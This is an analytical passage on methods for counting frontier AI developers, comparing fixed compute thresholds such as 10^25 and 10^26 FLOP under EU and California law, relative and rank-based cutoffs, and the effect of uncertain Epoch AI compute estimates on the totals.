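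The same approach helps with models just below a threshold. Epoch identified 22 models, beyond the 33 on its list, that it believed were under 10^25 FLOP but could not confidently rule out. A simple count leaves them out. If each had a one-in-five chance of exceeding the threshold, they would add 4.4 models to the expected total. They would add fewer developers, since some of the models may come from companies already on the list.

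Adding probabilities gives the right expected count even if the errors are correlated, but it doesn't show how far the true count might be from it. The errors are likely to be correlated here because the estimates share assumptions. For example, Denain and Wu use one utilization rate and one chip price for all models in each run of their simulation, reasoning that these mostly reflect market conditions. The chance that xAI was the only developer above 10^26 would be about one in six if the errors in the table were independent and about one half if they all moved together, with an expected count of 2.5 in both cases.

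Correlation matters even more among models from a single developer. Epoch's reasoning about Claude Opus 4 starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so an error in the older model's estimate carries over to the newer one. Suppose a developer has three models, each with a 30 percent chance of passing the threshold. The chance that at least one passes is 66 percent if the errors are independent, but 30 percent if they are perfectly correlated. The expected number of models that pass is 0.9 in both cases. Someone who treats correlated estimates as independent will therefore count too many developers, even with the right probability for every model.

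### Closed models released in 2026

These methods need some evidence to start from, and developers of closed models have been providing less of it. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined the public record for 62 models up to 12 August 2026. All 35 models with published weights had a compute estimate, but only 8 of the 27 closed models did. None of the closed models released in 2026 had one. Costa chose the models for a particular analysis and does not claim to cover every release, so a closed 2026 model outside the sample may have an estimate.

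OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that training used 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days, but does not confirm the type of chip. If the chips were as fast as H100s and ran at 30 to 50 percent utilization, the total would be between 2.3 × 10^26 and 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Chips two and a half times as fast would raise the upper end to about 1.3 × 10^27. If the report is accurate and most of the chips worked on this one model throughout, OpenAI very likely passes 10^26, but whether it passes 10^27 depends on the type of chip.

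Infobae also gives a cost of $500 million to $1 billion, which comes from multiplying the same chips and days by $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour. The cost adds no independent evidence about training compute, because dividing it by the price would only recover the original chip-hours.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. A developer's capacity limits how large a training run could have been, but the run may have used only a small part of it.

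Treating developers without a compute estimate as non-frontier would bias the count towards those that publish their weights. The count could also fall just because leading companies had become more secretive. It is better to list developers without estimates separately and give the count as a range. The lower figure would exclude all of them, and the upper figure would include every one that could plausibly have qualified.

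The counter should also decide in advance whose figures to accept. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question about the first model to reach 10^27 FLOP, gives priority to a developer's own statement, then to Epoch's estimate, and then to expert judgement if Epoch has stopped publishing estimates. Epoch's confidence label does not affect the outcome. When the question opened in September 2025, Epoch's largest estimate was 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4.

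### Delay and selection in the databases

A database can also miss models or add them late. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* says that the most prominent releases usually appear within days but that others can take months. When Rahman, Owen and You searched for models above 10^23 FLOP for *Tracking large-scale AI models* (2024), they found many in Chinese-language media that they had not known about. A company may also sell a chatbot without making clear whether it trained the underlying model or licensed it.

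Many analyses use only Epoch AI's "notable" models, which must meet at least one of several criteria, such as more than 5,000 citations, a million monthly users, state-of-the-art performance or a large training budget. Because of the budget criterion, this filter excludes few models near the frontier, but it excludes many far below it. In its 2025 projections, Epoch reported at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP, of which 156 were notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate.

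Missing compute estimates can change which developers appear important as well as how many are counted. Rahman and colleagues found 81 models with confirmed compute above 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that might exceed that threshold. Including the unconfirmed models moved Anthropic and Alibaba up the developer ranking.

Late estimates mainly affect the end of a time series. Epoch's count of notable models with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch attributes this mostly to incomplete data, partly because smaller models may need years to collect enough citations. A drop in the latest year is therefore weak evidence that fewer organizations are training large models. The RAND question is settled only once Epoch's figure is available, and the result is then dated to the model's publication. Anyone counting developers can similarly revise earlier totals as estimates arrive, as long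 as they keep the old versions so that readers can tell a revision from a real change.

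## Fixed compute thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

Governments set the two fixed compute thresholds in common use, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, to decide which companies should report on their models or take extra precautions. Neither was meant for counting developers, and each gives some odd results when used that way.

### Where the numbers come from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report on models that could seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health, for example by making weapons easier to build. Deciding whether a model fits that description takes judgement, so Biden instructed the Department of Commerce to draw up technical conditions. Until it did, the threshold was 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that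 this gave companies an objective test in place of a subjective one.

The general threshold was about five times the estimated compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. Grok-3, the first model above the threshold in Epoch AI's data, came out a month after President Trump rescinded the order. Going by release dates, no developer exceeded the threshold while the order was in force.

The EU's threshold is lower, at 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can also designate a model below it as posing "systemic risk", either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Commission can consider the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users, among other things. A count of developers above 10^25 FLOP therefore only approximates the EU's category. Under Biden's placeholder, by contrast, compute alone determined whether a general-purpose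 model was covered.

In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that used the 10^26 FLOP threshold. An early version also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024, which would have included newer models that reached that performance with less compute. The final version dropped that alternative and covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group of experts for advice, which they gave in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The legislature then passed a narrower law, SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold.

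### SB 53 and its revenue test

SB 53 is unusually useful for counting developers because it defines the developer as well as the model. In the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research site, a frontier developer is "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those the developer later uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

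The words "has trained" carry no time limit, so a count based on this definition is cumulative. The developer must also have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. This appears to exclude a company that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model.

A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it or has the same owner. All frontier developers must publish a basic report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large ones must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

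Four invented companies show how the revenue test affects the count:

| Developer | Largest run (FLOP) | Own revenue | Affiliates' revenue | Status under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 × 10^26 | $2 billion | None | Large frontier developer |
| Q | 2 × 10^26 | $80 million | $15 billion | Large frontier developer |
| R | 1.5 × 10^26 | $300 million | None | Frontier developer |
| S | 4 × 10^25 | $90 billion | None | Neither |

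The compute test alone gives three developers: P, Q and R. Adding the $500 million revenue test leaves P and Q. The revenue test alone would give P, Q and S. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written while the bill was still in the legislature, the revenue limit was originally $100 million, which would have made R a large developer as well.

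Q counts as large only because its affiliates' revenue is included. xAI has been in a similar position since SpaceX acquired it, because SpaceX's revenue now counts towards its total. R could become large by selling more, without training a new model, but its status would not change until the following calendar year.

Bommasani and colleagues advise against using general measures of company size to decide who is covered. Such measures can exclude a small company with an influential model, such as DeepSeek, and include a huge company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Saudi Aramco, an oil company whose one model on Epoch's list is barely above 10^25 FLOP, comes close to the second case. SB 53 largely avoids both problems because it applies its revenue test only to developers that have already passed its compute test. However, a small company with a very capable model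 still gets the lighter set of duties.

SB 1047's $100 million test applied to spending on a single model, which is more closely related to compute. At 40 percent utilization, an Nvidia H100 performs about 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $139 million, so any developer that met the compute test would also meet the spending test. Below $1.44 an hour, a developer could exceed 10^26 FLOP without being covered. The spending test would therefore have had no effect at first, but would have raised the effective compute threshold as computing became cheaper.

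### Applying the thresholds to Epoch's list

We can apply both thresholds to real developers using Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, which appears to be the latest edition. The table shows how many developers have at least one model at or above each threshold, depending on which of Epoch AI's estimates we accept.

| Threshold (FLOP) | All estimates | Excluding "speculative" | "High-precision" only |
|---|---|---|---|
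| 10^25 | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| 2 × 10^25 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 × 10^25 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling the lower threshold to 2 × 10^25 FLOP removes NVIDIA, Huawei, Inflection and Saudi Aramco, a third of the developers. Mistral still counts, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch labels that estimate low-precision. Because so many developers are just above 10^25 FLOP, small revisions to the estimates can easily change the total of twelve. The counts in the lower rows could be too low because some listed models have no compute estimate.

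The seven developers in the last column are xAI, Meta, NVIDIA, ByteDance, Zhipu, Huawei and Inflection. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are missing because they disclose too little for a precise estimate, although almost any informal list of frontier developers would begin with them. Requiring precise estimates makes each inclusion more reliable, but here it makes the overall count much less believable.

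Epoch's search method may also have affected who is on the list. Epoch reviewed every recent release from seven developers known to have enough hardware, but found many of the others by searching leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as weaker models known to exceed 10^25 FLOP. It could easily have missed a little-known company that used a lot of compute to train a poor model.

Epoch AI has since revised some of its figures. A 2026 table, published with a note on GPT-4's long lead in capability, puts GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, about six times Epoch's earlier estimate, and Grok-3 at 3.5 × 10^26. It gives no figure for Claude Opus 4. Two developers are still above 10^26, but they are now xAI and OpenAI instead of xAI and Anthropic. Keeping the old estimate for Claude Opus 4 would bring the count to three. At 10^25, a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen3-Max, released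 in September 2025, adds Alibaba as a thirteenth developer.

A recency window could remove OpenAI from the count at 10^26 FLOP. GPT-5, the flagship that followed GPT-4.5, is estimated at only 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the table has no figures for the later GPT-5 models. Under a twelve-month window, OpenAI would therefore have left the count in February 2026, when GPT-4.5 passed the age limit. If press reports about the training of GPT-6 Astra are accurate, OpenAI would return that September.

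### How quickly a fixed threshold falls behind

Suppose a government sets a threshold at exactly the size of the largest training run. In its median projection, Epoch AI assumes that the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. After t years the largest run is 4.6^t times the threshold, so the time until it is ten times as large is:

t = ln(10) / ln(4.6) ≈ 1.51 years, or about 18 months

The time compute takes to grow tenfold does not depend much on the exact growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. At those rates, a tenfold increase takes about 15 to 20 months. The increase from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok-3 in February 2025 fits this estimate fairly well. Compute grew 17- to 22-fold in just under two years, depending on the estimate used for Grok-3, which is 4.3- to 5-fold a year.

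By the same arithmetic, the count rises even if smaller developers never gain on the leader. A developer whose largest run is always a tenth the size of the leader's reaches the threshold 18 months after the leader, and one whose largest run is always a hundredth the size reaches it three years after.

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold can grow quickly. Rahman and colleagues found two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and more than 40 released in 2023. Epoch expects a similar rise at 10^26 FLOP, from a few models in 2025 to over 200 by 2030.

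Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects to fixed thresholds partly for this reason. He expects them eventually to cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply with rules written for the leaders. This objection is serious if the purpose is to regulate the most advanced developers. It matters less for finding everyone who can build a model above a certain level of danger, because a model doesn't become safer when somebody else trains a larger one.

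A fixed spending threshold also becomes outdated, but more slowly than a compute threshold. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year while their compute grows fivefold, which implies that each operation becomes about 30 percent cheaper each year. At those rates, the largest training run would go from matching a threshold to reaching ten times that level in about 22 months if the threshold were set in dollars, and in about 17 months if it were set in compute.

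The largest known training run has recently fallen behind the trend. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and its training used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 4.6-fold growth a year, the largest run should have reached 10^27 FLOP by about the end of 2025, but Grok 4 is still the largest known run in Epoch's summary. The 10^25 threshold is 2 percent of Grok 4's estimated compute, and the 10^26 threshold is 20 percent.

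One explanation is that developers have put more of their compute into experiments and better algorithms instead of larger training runs, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggests. The low estimate for GPT-5 is consistent with this. Secrecy is another possible explanation, and if it is the main one, the thresholds are more outdated than they appear.

Both the EU and California planned for updates. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold itself. California's legislators considered letting the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer, but removed that power before passing SB 53. The California Department of Technology explains that it must instead recommend changes to the legislature by January 2027 and every year after that, so that "frontier developer" continues to apply to developers "who are themselves at the frontier".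 Even if the frontier moves, the threshold stays fixed until the legislature changes it.

### Whether compute identifies the most capable models

Compute is a reasonable guide to capability when developers use similar methods. In July 2024, Meta released three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same day. The models used 1.2 × 10^24, 7.9 × 10^24 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and they score 115, 125 and 129 respectively on Epoch's capability index.

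The relationship is much weaker across developers and years, as these estimates and scores from Epoch's 2026 table show:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 120.9 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 139.7 |
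| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.7 |

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP includes Mistral Large, although that model scores about five points below the original GPT-4, which was almost a year older. The uncertainty around its score is wide, but Mistral Large is still hard to call a frontier model. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max also passes the threshold, but it is no better than a smaller Qwen3 model that doesn't. Qwen3-Max scores 144.2, while the smaller model, from two months earlier, scores 145.0 with a third of the compute.

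The exclusions are more troubling. At the end of 2024, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP counted Meta but left out DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek-V3 scores four points higher than Llama 3.1-405B (with overlapping confidence intervals) and used less than a tenth of the compute. A month later, DeepSeek released R1, which scores about the same as Grok-3 and used one hundredth of the compute.

DeepSeek is still just below the threshold in the 2026 table. Epoch considers its compute estimate for V4-Pro accurate to within a factor of ten, so the earlier formula for uncertain estimates gives the model about a 49 percent chance of exceeding 10^25 FLOP. This makes it uncertain whether DeepSeek belongs in the count, even though V4-Pro scores almost as high as GPT-5. For V3, which has a lower and more reliable estimate, the chance of exceeding the threshold is only about 5 percent.

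The thresholds probably also miss some capable small reasoning models. Epoch thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably all below 10^25 FLOP because of their size. Yet o3-mini scores 141.4, almost four points higher than GPT-4.5, and o4-mini scores 146.5. OpenAI would still be counted because it has larger models, but a company whose best model was equivalent to o4-mini would not be.

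Reasoning models are a problem for compute thresholds because they can gain capability with little extra training compute. By Epoch's estimates, turning V3 into R1 added roughly 6 percent to its training compute and raised the score by almost seven points. Training compute also excludes the computation R1 does while answering. SB 53 sensibly includes reinforcement learning in the total, but an extra 6 percent will rarely take a model across a threshold.

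An informal list gives a similar result. Bommasani and colleagues name eight developers whose models were notable examples of the frontier in March 2025. Three of them, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, have no model on Epoch's mid-2025 list.

Better algorithms make such exclusions more common over time. If the compute needed for a given result halves every year, a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024 needs 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026. Ball gives a much faster improvement of about 400 percent a year. If that means a fivefold gain each year, the 2026 figure is 4 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold. A fixed threshold can therefore include developers that are far behind the leader while missing others whose models are as capable as those it was written to cover.

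### Why governments still use compute

The main argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate how much compute it will use before training starts, and usually has to for its own budget. It can run most evaluations only after training, and can find out how many people use a model only after release. Governments that want a company to take precautions during training need a test that the company can apply before training starts. When the California Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance if a definition covers them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

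According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, compute is also harder to manipulate than a model's size or the amount of its training data, and is more closely related to performance. Compute is harder for outsiders to check than a benchmark score because they need information from the data centre's operator, but they do not have to agree first on which abilities matter.

Bommasani and colleagues accept these advantages but conclude that compute should not be used alone. They think it may work best as an easily applied first filter for finding developers that deserve closer scrutiny. Besides efficiency gains and reasoning models, they point out that models for different kinds of data need very different amounts of compute, and that training compute doesn't measure how widely a model is used. The EU's approach is close to what they recommend because the Commission can include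 models below the threshold and exclude models above it. SB 53 is further from their recommendation because it uses compute alone to determine who is a frontier developer.

Ball would drop thresholds based on models and regulate companies instead, partly because developers now update their models almost weekly. This would avoid arguments about which version of a model counts, but it would still require a way to decide which companies are at the frontier, and the usual measures of company size do that badly.

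The argument for using compute as a first filter is convincing for a regulator, but it implies a lower threshold than most people use. A second test can remove weak models that pass the filter, but it can't recover strong ones that the filter excludes. By that reasoning, 10^26 FLOP is a poor first filter, and even 10^25 is too high because it excludes DeepSeek-V3 and R1.

The timing advantage of compute mostly disappears for an outside counter, because the developer knows its compute in advance but the public may never learn it. Benchmark scores, by contrast, often appear on the day of release. An outside counter could still screen models by compute, with a threshold of, say, 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and then check the scores of every model that passes. Both DeepSeek models would pass, but the screen would miss Microsoft's Phi-4, which scores slightly higher than Llama 3.1-405B despite being trained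 with less than 10^24 FLOP.

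## Compute measured against the largest training run

A fixed threshold falls behind as training runs grow, and somebody has to keep raising it. A relative threshold rises by itself because it depends on the largest run. If C is the compute of a developer's largest run and M is the compute of the largest run anyone has made so far, the developer counts when:

C ≥ M / 10^d

Here d is the greatest permitted distance from the leader, in orders of magnitude. The leader always passes, so the count cannot fall below one. If every developer multiplies its largest run by the same factor, the count stays the same.

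### How far behind the leader a developer can be

The table applies four values of the permitted distance, d, to Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, where Grok-3 is the largest run at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The lag is how long the largest run takes to grow by d if it grows fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude), the rate given in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

| d | Share of the largest run | Cutoff (FLOP) | Equivalent lag | Developers |
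|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 1.45 × 10^26 | 9 months | 2 |
| 1 | 10% | 4.6 × 10^25 | 17 months | 5 |
| 1.5 | 3.2% | 1.45 × 10^25 | 26 months | 9 |
| 2 | 1% | 4.6 × 10^24 | 34 months | At least 13 |

At d = 0.5, only xAI and Anthropic qualify, and Anthropic passes by just 3 percent, based on a speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4. At d = 1, OpenAI and Google also qualify, as does Meta if the unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth counts. The last row includes all twelve developers on the list plus Alibaba, whose Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Other developers may also qualify, because the list leaves out models below 10^25 FLOP.

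Even d = 2 leaves out DeepSeek, although its R1 model roughly matches Grok-3 on Epoch's capability index. A relative threshold does not go out of date, but it is still a poor guide to capability.

Small values of d also require better data than usually exists. The error range of estimates that Epoch labels "Confident" is about as wide as the whole band at d = 0.5, and for "Likely" estimates it is as wide as the band at d = 1.

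It is still common to count models within one order of magnitude of the largest training run. Epoch AI's projections define models "near the largest training run" this way and find a historical median of only three a year. Three models can come from at most three developers, so a very small group of frontier developers would not be unusual.

### How Grok-3 emptied the group

At d = 1, the release of Grok-3 in February 2025 cut the count from twelve developers to two. The table below uses Epoch AI's mid-2025 estimates, includes only released models and has no recency window. The date for Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and its compute figure comes from Epoch AI's research summary.

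| Date in 2025 | Release | Largest run (FLOP) | Cutoff (FLOP) | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | None | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 12 |
| 17 February | Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 2 |
| 27 February | GPT-4.5 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 3 |
| 22 May | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 4 |
| 9 July | Grok 4 | About 5 × 10^26 | About 5 × 10^25 | 4 |

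The first twelve match Epoch's list except that Alibaba replaces Huawei. Huawei did not present Pangu Ultra until April 2025, and the cutoff was low enough to include Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B.

Before Grok-3, the released model with the largest estimated training compute was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok-3 used about nine times as much, which raised the cutoff by the same factor. Only xAI and Google stayed above it, and ten developers fell below it although their models had not changed. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, both at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, used about 8 percent as much compute as Grok-3, as did Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, both at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

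OpenAI returned to the count ten days later with GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic was out of the count for three months. It released Claude 3.7 Sonnet a week after Grok-3, but Epoch's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the cutoff, though the estimate's range extends well above it. Anthropic returned with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, although the compute estimates for both are speculative. Meta did not return because it had not released Behemoth.

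Google could also have dropped out of the count. Gemini 1.0 Ultra was more than a year old when Grok-3 came out, so a twelve-month recency window would have left xAI as the only frontier developer. After Grok 4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra is exactly at the threshold, as far as the rounded figures can show.

### Errors in the leader's estimate

Several models that were already public in February 2025 have no compute estimate: OpenAI's o1 and Sora, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and Veo 2. Epoch thinks training each one took more than 10^25 FLOP but doesn't estimate how much more. If o1 took more than 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, OpenAI never left the group. GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Veo 3, which came out that spring, have no estimates either.

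A missing or mistaken estimate distorts the count more under a relative rule than under a fixed one, because an error in the leader's figure changes the cutoff for every developer. Epoch's 2026 table lowered the estimate for Grok-3 by 24 percent, from 4.6 × 10^26 to 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the older models' estimates stay the same, this lowers the cutoff on the day of Grok-3's release to 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The count then rises from two developers, xAI and Google, to six, with the addition of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Zhipu.

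Ten days later, the estimate for GPT-4.5 in the same table rose to 3.8 × 10^26, which would make it the largest training run. The cutoff would rise to 3.8 × 10^25, excluding Anthropic and Zhipu and leaving Meta exactly at the cutoff.

The formula for the chance of passing a fixed threshold can be extended to include the leader's uncertainty. If the 90 percent intervals for C and M extend by factors f and g in each direction, and the errors are independent, then:

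chance of passing = Φ(1.645 × log(C × 10^d / M) / √((log f)² + (log g)²))

With the mid-2025 estimates and the same factors as before (3 for high-precision estimates and 5 for low-precision ones), Google has a 53 percent chance of passing on the day of Grok-3's release, OpenAI has a 44 percent chance, and Meta, Anthropic and Zhipu each have a 42 percent chance. It is hard to justify including Google and excluding the other four when the differences are this small. Adding the chances for all twelve developers gives an expected count of about four, twice the simple count. The true count could easily be far from four, however, because an error in Grok-3's estimate shifts the results for all the other developers in the same direction.

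It is again uncertain in 2026 which training run is the largest. If it is still Grok 4's, the cutoff at d = 1 is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If GPT-6 Astra's training compute is at the upper end of the range implied by press reports, the cutoff is 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is higher than Epoch's estimates for GPT-5 and for every Google model on its list.

### A large run that does not produce the best model

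A relative compute rule assumes the largest training run is a good marker of the frontier. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any other model to date, yet it was not judged markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some suspect the model lacked algorithmic improvements other laboratories had made.

In that case xAI raised the threshold for its rivals without advancing the frontier of capability very much. In principle, a rich company with poor methods could train a mediocre model with 2 × 10^28 FLOP and exclude every other developer at d = 1. Under a fixed threshold, an inefficient run can wrongly add the company that made it but cannot remove anyone else.

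Relative rules are awkward for regulation. A developer can calculate its own compute before training, but not its rivals', so it may not know whether a law will cover it. A company could also suddenly lose its legal duties because a competitor released a model trained with more compute.

For someone studying competition, a sudden fall in the count may be correct. If one developer can afford runs ten times the size of anyone else's, and those runs produce better models, the others have fallen out of the leading group. The Grok-3 example does not fit this case because the larger run did not produce a better model.

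### Ranking the largest runs

A rank-based rule avoids ratios. Epoch AI's *AI Models*, the main page of its database, defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when they were released. In April 2025, the page used the top five. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records on 2 May 2025 only that the criterion "was clarified". Epoch AI still uses a top-five cutoff to measure growth in training compute among language models and to analyze how long training runs last. Two Epoch AI analyses of "frontier models" may therefore cover different models.

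Rankings are much less sensitive to an unusually large run. Just before Grok-3, the ten largest released models with compute estimates on the mid-2025 list came from eight developers (Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Zhipu, xAI, ByteDance and Mistral). Grok-3 entered in first place and displaced one model. That left GPT-4 and Mistral Large 2 tied for tenth at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the list had seven or eight developers, depending on which model is counted. At d = 1, the same release removed ten developers from the count.

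By mid-2025, the ten largest released models came from six developers: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Zhipu. The five largest came from four developers, with two from Anthropic.

The drawback of a ranking is that it doesn't measure how far each model is behind the leader. The tenth-largest model counts whether it was trained with half the leader's compute or a thousandth of it. A ranking can also exclude a developer because a competitor released several similar models. If OpenAI had released ten models slightly larger than everyone else's, they would have filled the whole list.

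Ranking developers by their largest run, instead of ranking models, prevents that crowding but defeats the purpose of counting. A top-ten rule always counts ten developers, as long as at least ten exist, so it can show who has entered or left the group but not whether the group has grown.

Epoch's definition classifies models by their rank "at the time of their release," so a model keeps its frontier label after larger models overtake it. A count of developers with at least one such model therefore never falls unless it is also limited to recent models. The figures above are for the current top ten, which a model leaves once enough larger ones are released.

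### Steadier reference points

Measuring from the second-largest run instead of the largest could keep a single release from emptying the group. When Grok-3 came out, the second-largest run was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so the cutoff at d = 1 would have stayed at 5 × 10^24 FLOP and all twelve developers would have remained. GPT-4.5 would have raised the cutoff to 6.4 × 10^24, still low enough for all of them. In May, Claude Opus 4 became the second-largest run, which would have raised the cutoff to 1.5 × 10^25. There would have been thirteen developers by then, including Huawei, and nine would have remained. With the third-largest run as the reference, the cutoff in May would have been 6.4 × 10^24 and all thirteen would have passed.

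The reference should use only one run per developer. On these estimates, xAI had the two largest runs after July 2025, Grok 4 and Grok-3. Using the second-largest model would put the cutoff back at 4.6 × 10^25 and remove the protection against a single dominant developer.

A trailing average makes the change gradual. Suppose the counter records the largest run to date every month and divides the average of the last twelve values by ten. The geometric mean suits compute better than the ordinary mean, because one very large value dominates an ordinary mean. Starting from 5.0 × 10^25, and ignoring the small increase from Grok 4, the two averages give these cutoffs after Grok-3:

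| Monthly values that include Grok-3 | Cutoff, geometric mean (FLOP) | Cutoff, ordinary mean (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 12 | 6.0 × 10^24 | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| 6 of 12 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| 12 of 12 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 |

Halfway through the year, nine developers on the mid-2025 list pass the cutoff based on the geometric average, and six pass the one based on the ordinary average. Both cutoffs eventually reach the basic rule's cutoff, but other developers have up to a year to release larger models before then.

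Measuring from a trend line instead would have made the problem worse in early 2025. A line that starts at GPT-4 and grows fivefold a year passes almost exactly through Grok-3. But for more than a year before Grok-3, no known run had clearly exceeded Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so the largest known run had fallen far below the line. At d = 1, the trend-based cutoff in January 2025 was about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which only Google passed. If the slowdown had continued, Google would also have fallen below the cutoff, and the count would have been zero.

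Measuring from the second-largest run, with one run per developer, is probably the best of these remedies for a public count. It is easy to explain and needs no choice of averaging period. But it hides a real lead by a single developer, so it should appear beside the ordinary relative count.

### Definitions written for forecasting questions

People who write forecasting questions need a definition that will still work when the questions resolve years later. One 2023 list of questions counts a lab as leading if, in the past two years, it has done a training run with at least a hundredth of the compute of the largest run up to that point.

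This method combines d = 2 with a 24-month recency window. It compares each run with the largest run at the time, so another developer's later release cannot remove a developer that has already qualified. At d = 1, the same method would have kept all twelve developers in the group on the day Grok-3 was released. They would have left one at a time, as their qualifying runs became more than 24 months old.

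The drawback is that developers can stay in the count after falling far behind. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, it grows 25-fold in two years. A developer that qualified with 1/100 of the leader's compute and trained nothing larger would have 1/2,500 of it by the end of its two years.

On the forecasting platform Metaculus, dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred (2023) asked *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* By November 2025, Metaculus's estimate from 67 forecasters was six, with a range of 4.64 to 8.06, up from 5.56 two months earlier. A market on the same question at Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, stood at 6.5 in December.

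Metaculus's public summary of the question gives neither the exact criteria nor the final result. A related Manifold question, *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, copied from Metaculus, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind as the frontier labs on 28 April 2023. It adds that Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face would be among those to join the list if they used about ten times more training compute. The definition therefore seems to depend on compute, and the allowed distance from the largest training run may have been one order of magnitude.

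Two questions about China support this reading. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) is about a lab. *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model with at least* (Metaculus, 2023) set a threshold of 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, described in its title as about 10 percent of GPT-4. Both opened on 30 May 2023 and resolved on 28 May 2024, the lab question as "Yes".

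The match does not show whether the cutoff was meant to move as the largest run grew. If it was, Gemini 1.0 Ultra would have raised it to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the largest run, by May 2024. Epoch AI lists Zhipu's GLM-4, from January 2024, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so it passes both the original cutoff and the higher one.

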